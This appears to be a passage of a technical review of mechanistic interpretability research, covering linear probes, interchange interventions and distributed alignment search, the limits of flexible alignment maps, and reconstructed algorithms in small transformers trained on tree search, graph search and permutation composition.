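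h = μ + *a*A + *b*B + *ab*I

where μ is the overall average and A, B and I are directions in the hidden state. If the network only stored the two colours, I would be zero. When all four combinations are equally common, a probe that uses only a weighted sum of *a* and *b* can tell matches from mismatches at most 75% of the time, because it must get at least one of the four combinations wrong. A linear probe can do better only if the network has created something that depends on both colours together.

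In Shu's experiments, the *ab* term made up 9% of the three terms' total squared size in an early layer of GPT-2 and 49% in a middle layer. A linear probe on the middle layer identified whether the colours matched 84.6% of the time. Reading each colour separately and then comparing them was right 78.6% of the time. The direct probe beat the 75% limit, which is good evidence that GPT-2, and not the probe, had combined the two facts.

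The advantage of reading the relation directly depended on where Shu looked. He also used a statistical method to estimate the input from the hidden state, and tried both approaches on the part of the estimate that contained the original facts. There, comparing the separately read colours was right every time, while reading the match directly was right 87% of the time. Researchers who look in only one place might conclude that a network holds only the parts, or that it holds the relation more clearly than the parts. Matching two colours takes a single comparison, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 could use one relation to calculate another.

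### Values that can be read but aren't needed

A network can also compute a value that it doesn't use in its answer. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a likely example in a later paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series. They generated school-style arithmetic problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, where most quantities depended on several others. They shuffled the sentences and kept the numbers small by using remainders after division by 23.

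A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch to write out solutions one step at a time got 99% of new problems right and solved problems that needed more steps than any in its training data. No test problem shared its solution template with a training problem, and the harder set had at least 90 trillion possible templates, so the network couldn't have memorised them all.

Because the network wrote down each intermediate quantity, Ye and colleagues used probes to study its planning rather than to find sub-results. Before the network began to write, a probe could identify which quantities the solution would need. This fits the network's solutions, which almost never included an unnecessary step.

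Before the network had received the question, probes could also identify with good accuracy which quantities depended on which others. Finding these dependencies involves composing relations. If the number of backpacks depends on the number of classrooms, which depends on the number of schools, then the number of backpacks also depends on the number of schools. The network had to compute these dependencies within its layers, because its training solutions never listed them.

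However, many of the dependencies are irrelevant to the question that follows, so the problems can be solved without working them all out. A probe that can read such a relation doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

Ye and colleagues found that they could sometimes predict the network's mistakes from its hidden states before it started writing. This links the probe results to the network's behavior, but an error in processing the problem could cause both the unusual hidden state and the wrong answer. To show that the answer depends on a value, researchers must change that value inside the network, as an interchange intervention does.

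## Swapping sub-results to test whether the network uses them

In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of a network's hidden state from one run into another run and check whether the answer changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

One of the best-studied examples is *hierarchical equality*. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to compute

(w = x) = (y = z)

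The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares these two sub-results.

### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose the first input, the *base*, is (A, B, C, C). The left pair doesn't match and the right pair does, so the answer is false. The second input, the *source*, is (D, D, E, F). Its left pair matches and its right pair doesn't, so the answer is also false.

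If we run the algorithm on the base but replace its left sub-result with the source's, the left value is now true and the right value is still true, so the answer becomes true. Neither input gives this answer on its own, so a network couldn't produce it just because the swap had copied the source's final answer.

Another algorithm might simply hold on to the first object and leave all the comparing to the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, but it predicts a different result for the same two inputs:

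| Value taken from the source | What the last step compares | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The left pair matches" | true with true | true |
| The first object, D | (D = B) with (C = C) | false |

The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

IIA = (1/|X|<sup>2</sup>) · Σ<sub>b,s</sub> [N<sub>s→b</sub> = A<sub>s→b</sub>]

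X is the set of inputs, N<sub>s→b</sub> is the network's answer on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and A<sub>s→b</sub> is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. When a test swaps both sub-results at once, each from a different source, the sum covers every combination of three inputs and the exponent becomes 3. In practice, researchers use a large sample of the combinations.

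On this task, an IIA of 50% is no better than chance. Even if a swap changes nothing in the network, the output still matches the algorithm's whenever the base and source have the same left sub-result, which happens half the time if both values are equally common.

### Finding where to swap

The algorithm's left sub-result is a single value, but the network's hidden state is a list of numbers. An *alignment map* specifies which part of the hidden state represents each variable of the algorithm. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own group of neurons, but networks often spread a value over many neurons and use each neuron for several values.

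Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons are

h<sub>1</sub> = 0.94x<sub>1</sub> − 0.34x<sub>2</sub>
h<sub>2</sub> = 0.34x<sub>1</sub> + 0.94x<sub>2</sub>

The network outputs "true" if h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gives a larger sum (1.88), so the network is always right.

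If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the first value should change the answer to "true". But copying h<sub>1</sub> from the source gives a total of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". This happens because the hidden state is the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so h<sub>1</sub> depends on both of them. If we rotate the hidden state back, the first coordinate is exactly x<sub>1</sub>. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a total of 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". Someone who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the two inputs separately.

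In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to learn it. For a rotation R, the new hidden state is

h<sub>new</sub> = R<sup>−1</sup>(K·R·h<sub>base</sub> + S·R·h<sub>source</sub>)

R rotates both hidden states, S selects the coordinates to take from the source, K keeps the remaining coordinates of the base, and R<sup>−1</sup> rotates the combined state back. Researchers choose the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. They then run many pairs of inputs and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the network's answers after each swap move closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights don't change.

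The search therefore looks for the view of the hidden state that most favours the hypothesis. This is reasonable if the range of possible views is narrow, but critics of the method have shown that it can go wrong when the range is wide.

### What the search found

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, using random lists of numbers as objects. It got every test problem right, including those with new objects. They then searched the network for three algorithms: one that computes both equalities, one that computes only the left equality before the last step, and one that holds only the first object. The table gives the best IIA for each layer across all layer widths and swap sizes they tried.

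| Algorithm and kind of map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Both equalities, nearest neuron-aligned map | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both equalities, brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left equality, learned rotation | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons, with eight rotated coordinates for each equality. Using one coordinate for each still gave a score of 0.88. No assignment of whole neurons came close to the best rotation, although the brute-force search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. Geiger and colleagues also derived an assignment of whole neurons from the learned rotation by finding the nearest one, and it did better than the brute-force search.

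By the third layer, IIA was close to chance. This would make sense if the network had already combined the two equalities into an answer, leaving no separate sub-results to swap.

These figures are the best of three attempts at learning each rotation, measured on the same data used to learn it. Reusing the training data probably makes little difference for this network, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorise the 640,000 examples.

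The results are good evidence that the first layer holds the two equalities in a form that the later layers use, but they don't show that the network has a recursive algorithm. The first step compares objects and the last compares truth values. A network with one reused equality module would use the same weights for both, but nothing in this network makes it do so. The task also never goes deeper than two levels, so it doesn't test whether the network would apply the step again.

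### When two stored words look like a relation

A swap can have the predicted effect even if the network hasn't computed the sub-result yet. If a hidden state stored w and x side by side, copying both from the source would change whether they match. A later layer could then compare them, and the test would still give a high IIA for the left equality.

Geiger and colleagues looked for this inside the part of the hidden state that they had matched to the left equality. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find a smaller part that held only the first object. If the network had stored the two objects separately, swapping this smaller part should have changed only the first object. The best IIA was 0.51, so they found no sign that the network stored the two objects separately within the equality.

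They concluded that the network represented equality independently of the objects. This goes a little further than their evidence, because they looked only for the first object of the left pair. They also showed only that no rotation could isolate this object, and a network can store information in ways that a rotation doesn't separate.

The same check gave the opposite result for the language model BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a kind of car. When both sentences contain "not", the direction reverses. "The people are not playing instruments" entails "The people are not playing sitars", but the reverse doesn't hold, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments.

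A simple algorithm works out whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the result if there is a negation. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, DAS matched this algorithm with an IIA of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split the part that seemed to hold the entailment relation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words at that point, and a later layer could work out the relation from them.

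The BERT figures also come from training data. A rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable angles, and the searches used between 10,000 and 24,000 examples, so a perfect score on those examples is weaker evidence than a perfect score for the 16-neuron network.

### Maps that can make any algorithm fit

A rotation is a very limited kind of map, but the general theory, *causal abstraction*, allows any map that can be reversed. The theory defines when a simple causal model, such as an algorithm, accurately summarizes a more detailed one, such as a network.

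*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a hypothetical circuit to show how much a flexible map can do. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches but never uses the result. Separately, it computes the whole answer from all four objects in a single step, without ever computing whether the right pair matches.

A flexible map can still find both equalities in this circuit. It takes the unused left value as it is and defines the right value as true exactly when the left value matches the final answer. For (A, B, C, C), the left value and the answer are both false, so the map correctly gives "true" for the right pair.

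To change the left value to true while keeping the right value true, the map must keep the left value and the answer in agreement, so it also changes the answer to true, as the two-equality algorithm predicts. The circuit passes every such test, but only because the map overwrites the answer whenever it is supposed to change a sub-result. A rotation of the left value and the answer couldn't produce this right value, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of two truth values equals 1 whenever they agree and 0 whenever they differ.

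Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If an alignment map can be any reversible function, one always exists that matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states, so each state still contains all the information in the input.
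- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The algorithm fits inside the network. Each of its variables can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the hidden state contains the whole input, so such a map can calculate any sub-result the algorithm uses and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map's inverse can produce a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and relies on the network only to retain the input and produce the final answer.

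Sutter and colleagues argue that most networks in use roughly satisfy these conditions. They prove the second for transformers with random starting weights, assuming exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory if the output layer is too narrow for the vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one by replacing the rotation with a *reversible neural network*, a small network whose input can be recovered from its output. With this map, IIA for the two-equality algorithm was close to perfect in all three layers of a network trained on hierarchical equality. The sub-results no longer seemed to be lost by the third layer, so their apparent loss depends on the choice of map as well as on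 the network.

They also tried it on a network with random weights. In the best of five attempts, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network answers at chance. The map must therefore have contributed much of the apparent algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues got even more extreme results with language models. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the second sentence began with the first or the second of the two names. They tested it on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but the complex map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

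They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A rotation may miss a sub-result that the network stores in a more complicated way, but a map flexible enough to find it may also find sub-results that aren't there. The same trade-off affects probes. Some networks do store information in complicated ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model whose answers depended on a variable stored non-linearly.

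### Making the test harder to pass

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations, or to linear maps more generally. Researchers can test whether the restriction is tight enough in a particular case by running the same search on an untrained network of the same size. When Geiger and colleagues did this in their original study, the best rotation could not raise IIA above chance in small networks with random weights. IIA did increase in layers hundreds or thousands of times wider than the 16-number input, because such layers contain many accidental effects for the search to exploit. A high score from a wide layer therefore means much more if the untrained version scores near chance.

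Linear searches can also fail on trained networks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in two versions of a language model that did column-by-column arithmetic. It used a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

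This failure is reassuring about the test, because it shows that a linear map can't fit just anything, but its implications for the model are less clear. The model might have stored the carry in another layer, across several positions, or non-linearly, or it might not have used a carry at all.

A second safeguard is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to learn it. The map in the theorem relies on complete information about every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they used different names for training and testing in the Juana and Kristi task, the learned map failed on the new names, where IIA was low.

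Ordinary held-out examples would not have revealed this. The high scores on untrained networks came from new examples, but the language-model examples reused the same names. A test of relational reasoning should therefore withhold names, or whole combinations of relations, from the search for the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard also report a study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which a linear map helped to predict how a model would do on variations of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variations included changing the currency.

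Comparing rival algorithms is another way to check whether the rotation could have fitted anything. If it could, it should have fitted both the two-equality algorithm and the first-object algorithm, since both solve the task. In the original experiment, the two-equality algorithm scored 1.00, but the first-object algorithm stayed near 0.50. Sutter and colleagues found the same difference with their non-linear map, despite the theorem.

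But this comparison is somewhat unfair, because an equality is a single true-or-false value, while an object in these experiments is a list of four numbers, which is harder to isolate and move. In further experiments, Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden states did contain the first object, and they suspect their map was too small to extract it. A low score therefore means only that a map of a certain size couldn't find the variable. Rival algorithms are easiest to compare when their variables are about equally complex.

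Even a perfect score may not identify a single location in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention while it remains unclear where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same two models can have several valid maps between them, and limits its maps to linear ones of bounded size.

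Swapping can also create hidden states that the network would never produce by itself, and its behaviour on those states may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far swapped states are from natural ones and compares this distance with IIA, including on out-of-distribution tasks.

### Linear maps can be misled too

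More recently, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in the linear test itself. Its example starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. If a neuron were added that recorded the subject's gender but had no outgoing connections, it couldn't affect the model's behaviour.

A linear map can still make gender seem to control the verb. Suppose the new neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", while another direction in the hidden state controls the verb, with −1 for singular subjects and positive values producing "are". The base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter". If we rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees and replace one of the rotated values in the base with the one from the source, we add half of the difference between −3 and +3 to the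 verb direction. Its value rises from −1 to +2, and the output changes from "is" to "are".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a separate direction that changes the output, although the network never connects them. They found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

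This brings back a problem that interchange interventions were supposed to solve. A probe may find a sub-result that the network never uses, like the irrelevant dependencies Ye and colleagues found. If the network also has a direction that changes its answer, a learned map might combine that direction with the unused sub-result and make the sub-result appear to matter.

The simplest version of this trick can't explain the result for hierarchical equality, because it would push the answer the same way every time the left pair changed from different to matching. In the two-equality algorithm, that change makes the answer true if the right pair matches and false if it doesn't. A task in which a sub-result always pushes the answer in one direction offers less protection against the trick. For example, a carried digit always increases a sum, and a move down the family tree always lowers the final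 generation.

Many researchers still treat a high IIA score as sufficient evidence. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, states that high IIA means the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

The theorem about flexible maps revives an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that some definitions of "implementing a computation" are so loose that almost any physical system would implement almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The theorem suggests that this requirement is too weak unless we also limit how the system may be divided into parts.

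Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of implementation anyway. In their definition, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system in new variables without losing information, and then group those variables into the algorithm's variables. The groups must respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. Rotating a layer of the equality network is one way to choose new variables.

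They accept that if any reversible change of variables is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't regard this as a fatal flaw, because each map would still provide real control over the network. Researchers could use it to set one variable while leaving the others alone, and to predict the result correctly. On their view, a causal explanation must let us answer this kind of what-if question, and even a strange map does so.

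They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps they had proved to exist. That is true for the first-object algorithm, but the maps learned for the two-equality algorithm scored well even on untrained networks. The difficulty of learning these maps therefore gives less protection against spurious matches than the remark suggests.

Their more persuasive argument is that a network can implement an algorithm without that algorithm explaining its behaviour. Researchers usually want to predict what the network will do next, including on new inputs and after further training, as well as describe what it did on the inputs they tested. A map that depends on the details of particular inputs can't help with this prediction, even if it satisfies the definition of implementation. The circuit with the unused left equality technically implements the two-equality algorithm,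 but that description would be misleading about how the circuit would handle new objects.

The same reasoning applies to whether a hidden state *represents* a sub-result. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions: the state must carry information about the sub-result, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A probe tests the first condition and an interchange intervention tests the second. The third would hold if, for example, a network gave the wrong final answer because it treated two different objects as the same.

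They illustrate a good explanation with a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work immediately with pairs of arrows, provided the child can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the original explanation was too broad. Researchers can give a network the same test by learning the alignment map on one set of objects and then swapping sub-results between problems that contain only new objects.

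## Algorithms read out of small trained transformers

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses an algorithm that researchers already have in mind. In a small network trained on a single task, researchers can also start from the weights and attention patterns and reconstruct the algorithm. They try to find the *circuit*, the set of components that carries out the computation, and describe what each layer contributes.

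### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes, and each node had at most two children. The input listed the 15 parent–child links in random order, followed by the goal leaf and the root, and the network had to write out the path one node at a time.

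The first step is the hardest because, if the root has two children, the links next to it don't indicate which child leads to the goal. Every node has only one parent, so it is easier to start at the goal and climb to the root. But the network has to output the path from the root down, so it must complete the climb within a single forward pass before it can output the first node.

The transformer had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. More than 10<sup>20</sup> labelled trees of this size exist, so it can't have memorised them. On short paths it works like this:

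- Layer 1 copies each parent's label to the position of its child, so that one position holds both ends of the link. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its answer.
- Layer 2 finds the link whose child is the goal and copies the parent to the last position.
- Layers 3 to 6 repeat the search, each starting from the parent that the previous layer found.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this *backward chaining*. Five of the six layers each move one link up the tree, so the network can cover five links. In general, *L* layers can cover *L* − 1 links. If the network reaches the root sooner, the remaining layers move no further.

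To test this account, they used *causal scrubbing*, which swaps hidden states that should be interchangeable if the account is right. For example, the head in layer 4 should contribute only the node three links above the goal, so its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that place. They made these swaps for each layer, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links. Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, which checks whether the answer changes as predicted, causal scrubbing checks whether anything else in the swapped state matters.

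The network therefore computes sub-results and applies what looks like one step to each of them in turn. But it has five copies of that step, each with its own weights, and no sixth copy for a longer climb. The evidence that the copies do the same thing is also uneven. Brinkmann and colleagues could examine the second layer's head directly in the weights, but this was intractable for the later heads because the small networks between the attention layers complicate the calculation. For those heads, they relied on the swaps.

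They connect this limit to *structural recursion*, in which a function's value for a structure depends on its values for the smaller parts. For example, the number of a person's descendants is the number of their children plus the number of each child's descendants, so a program can compute it by calling itself on each child. Dylan Zhang and colleagues had found that transformers struggle to learn such functions. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training makes a transformer unroll the whole recursion in one pass, which pushes it towards shortcuts. Their own network fits this explanation but is a weak test of it, because climbing from child to parent never requires combining the results from two branches, the harder part of most recursive functions.

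### Paths longer than the network is deep

Some of the trees had paths of more than five links, and the network used two further mechanisms for these.

The first relies on *register tokens*, input positions such as commas whose content the network no longer needs. Each register token traces a path upward from some node, while the last position traces one upward from the goal. The last two layers can then join overlapping path segments.

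The registers come before the goal in the text, so their starting nodes cannot depend on it. The starting nodes depend mostly on position. One register, for instance, usually started from node 6, unless node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Much of this work is wasted because many of the pieces are not on the path.

Brinkmann and colleagues read the pieces out of the registers with a linear probe, which scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with contents from another tree. This had no effect on performance for paths of up to four links and almost none at five, but it reduced performance considerably on longer paths, where the network should need the extra pieces.

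The other mechanism is a heuristic: heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. For every link in the tree except those from the current node to its children, the heads raise the parent's score and lower the child's. These adjustments roughly cancel out for most nodes with children. Leaves elsewhere in the tree only have their scores lowered, while the current node's children have their scores raised if they have children themselves.

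This guess is a shortcut, because it ignores how the candidates are related to the goal. It works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes for side branches. The model therefore reaches 99.7% accuracy by combining an exact procedure for short paths, pieces of paths that sometimes join up, and a guess that suits this particular set of trees. It would probably make more errors on larger trees with long side branches.

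### Merging sets of reachable nodes

A network could cover long distances much faster if it joined pieces of path at every layer. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found networks that do roughly this. Their task used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents and several children. The network received a list of links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path between them.

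Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly how many steps a solver must search before it can tell the right turn from a wrong one. Random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two. A network trained on them did badly even on lookaheads of five, although its training data included some. The researchers therefore designed training graphs with evenly distributed lookaheads and no useful cues. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested.

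In the recovered algorithm, each node's position stores a set of other nodes that it can reach or that can reach it. At each layer, attention selects a node at the edge of this set and merges in that node's set, so the distance covered can double each time, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. A transformer can do this for every node at once.

To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered individual nodes in the input to see what information each important attention step depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path through to the answer. Almost all examples met this standard in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

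This is good evidence that merging took place, but it doesn't rule out other methods. The analysis discards any attention step that doesn't fit the merging algorithm, so a heuristic could contribute to the same answer without appearing in the reconstruction. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### One path of eight links

Suppose the path from the root A to the goal I runs through B, C, D, E, F, G and H. A has another child, so the network needs to work out that B is on the way to I. The table gives the highest node each method has connected to I after each layer, assuming every merge is as large as possible.

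| After layer | Climbing one link per layer | Merging sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | H |
| 2 | H | G |
| 3 | G | E |
| 4 | F | A |
| 5 | E | |
| 6 | D | |

Merging reaches A in four layers. Climbing would take nine, and the tree network has only six, so it needs its registers. If one register starts from F and another from C, then by the end of layer 4 the last position has climbed from I to F, the first register from F to C, and the second from C to A. Layer 5 can join the first two pieces and layer 6 can add the third, which identifies B. If no register started in a useful place, the network has to pick a child of A without tracing the full path, and it will probably be right if A's other child is a leaf. Once it has written B, C and D, only five links remain and climbing alone is enough.

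The trained graph networks merged less efficiently than the table suggests. After layer 3, the set for I goes back to E. Layer 4 should add a set that goes from E back to A, extending the range from four links to eight. But it might instead copy from a position where E's set goes back only to C, which would extend the range to six. Saparov and colleagues found that many merges fell short in this way.

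They point out that training did not require the network to do better, because it had more layers than it needed for the graphs that fitted in its input. But this limited its length generalisation. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 and failed beyond that, although perfect merging over six layers could cover 32 links. The network learned an algorithm that could in principle extend much further, but learned it only well enough for its training data.

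### Larger graphs and written steps

Networks often failed to learn the merging algorithm when the graphs were larger. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share of runs that learned the task fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks reached an early plateau faster but showed no clear advantage in getting past it.

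Having the network write out its search helped only partly. In one version, it had to predict the next node to visit in a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible before backing up. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't make it easier.

Trees may be easier than general graphs because climbing to the root never involves a wrong turn, whereas exploring a graph requires keeping track of which branches remain. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines the task of Brinkmann and colleagues when a transformer can write down intermediate steps. It shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn the task by writing the path from the goal up to the root and then reversing it. The network still has to detect when it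 has reached the root and should start reversing the path.

Saparov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their main networks had hidden states of only 16 numbers, and they accept that much larger models might behave differently. DeepSeek-R1's later results on family trees and general graphs don't show how far a transformer can learn to search in a single pass, because that model could write out its reasoning.

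### Composing a series of shuffles

A series of shuffles is simpler to process than a graph because neighbouring items always belong together, so attention can follow a fixed pattern and the network doesn't have to find out which pieces to combine. To distinguish several possible algorithms, Li and colleagues trained or fine-tuned language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and required the models to give the arrangement after every shuffle.

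Li and colleagues used both probes and a version of activation patching to tell the algorithms apart. For the patching, they altered only the first shuffle in a sequence. They then ran the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer replaced the hidden states at the first few positions with those from the original. If the restored states contained everything from the first shuffle that was still needed to compute the answer, the model gave its original answer again.

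The number of positions they must restore depends on the algorithm. For a sequence of 16 shuffles, it should be:

| After layer | Composing step by step | Composing in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 2 | first 2 |
| 2 | first 3 | first 4 |
| 3 | first 4 | first 8 |
| 4 | first 5 | all 16 |

With pairing, after layer 3, position 8 holds the combined effect of the first eight shuffles. The last position then takes its information from position 8, so restoring only the first seven positions would not help.

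The models matched the pairing pattern, except that some first worked out the *parity* of the swaps (whether their number was odd or even), as the probes had also shown. In these models, certain early attention heads focused on the odd shuffles, which a model must do to count them. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the models that only paired.

Using parity causes a distinctive error in the patching test. Suppose the original first shuffle is even and the altered one is odd. The last position already contains the wrong parity after the early layers, so restoring the first eight positions after layer 3 no longer fully corrects the answer. The model should give an arrangement that is right except for its parity, which is the error Li and colleagues found.

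Both kinds of model worked almost perfectly up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The parity models got the full arrangement wrong first, but still got the parity right on longer sequences. This suggests that their weak point was composing the rest of the information, a step that Li and colleagues describe as brittle and perhaps partly memorised. The models that only paired generally did better on longer sequences.

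Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked step by step, and no model that used the constant-depth solution for three objects, which needs only the parity and a count that wraps round after three. Some models learned the parity half of this solution but still used pairing for the rest.

Li and colleagues point out that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. A model that combines updates in pairs would produce them, but so might a messier procedure with a similar flow of information. It is also unclear how far the results apply to other tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks where facts never change, tasks where new values overwrite old ones, and tasks with more complicated updates. Overwriting a value, unlike shuffling, can't be undone, and tasks that only overwrite values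 have no equivalent of parity. A model that tracks a story could still combine updates in pairs, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### One composition without any search

The pairing account doesn't explain how a network combines two shuffles once it has brought them together. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this step in isolation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Their networks had one hidden layer and were trained to take two permutations and output the single permutation equivalent to applying both in order. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs. The networks fitted their training pairs early. Much later, after a delay known as *grokking*, they became accurate on the held-out pairs, which a lookup table of the training pairs couldn't have answered.

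Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and look up which permutation matches the product. Such a set of matrices is called a *representation* ρ, and it has the property that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The score for each possible answer *c* is

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)<sup>−1</sup>)

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the matrices then cancel out to the one that changes nothing.

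Hours on a clock are a simpler case. Each hour is a rotation of 30°, so adding 9 hours and 5 hours means rotating by 270° and then by 150°. The total is 420°, which leaves the hand at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score for hour *c* is 2 cos(420° − 30°·*c*), which is 2 for the correct hour and about 1.7 for the hours on either side. The network computes a score for every possible answer at once, without searching through intermediate cases.

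In the main network for five objects, 119 of the 128 hidden units used a representation made up of 4 × 4 matrices. Another seven used parity, a representation that assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and the last two were inactive. The combined matrix ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11% of the variation in the 119 units, and the separate matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) accounted for most of the rest. Yet removing the combined matrix ruined the network's answers, while removing the separate ones made no difference. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the relevant hidden values with the exact matrices, the network's error fell.

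### A second explanation of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and disagreed. Apart from parity, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. They argued that most hidden units tested something simpler, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1.

The first shuffle moves that object to some place in between, and the second shuffle moves it on. A hidden unit adds one number for each shuffle:

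| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the object from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the object from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

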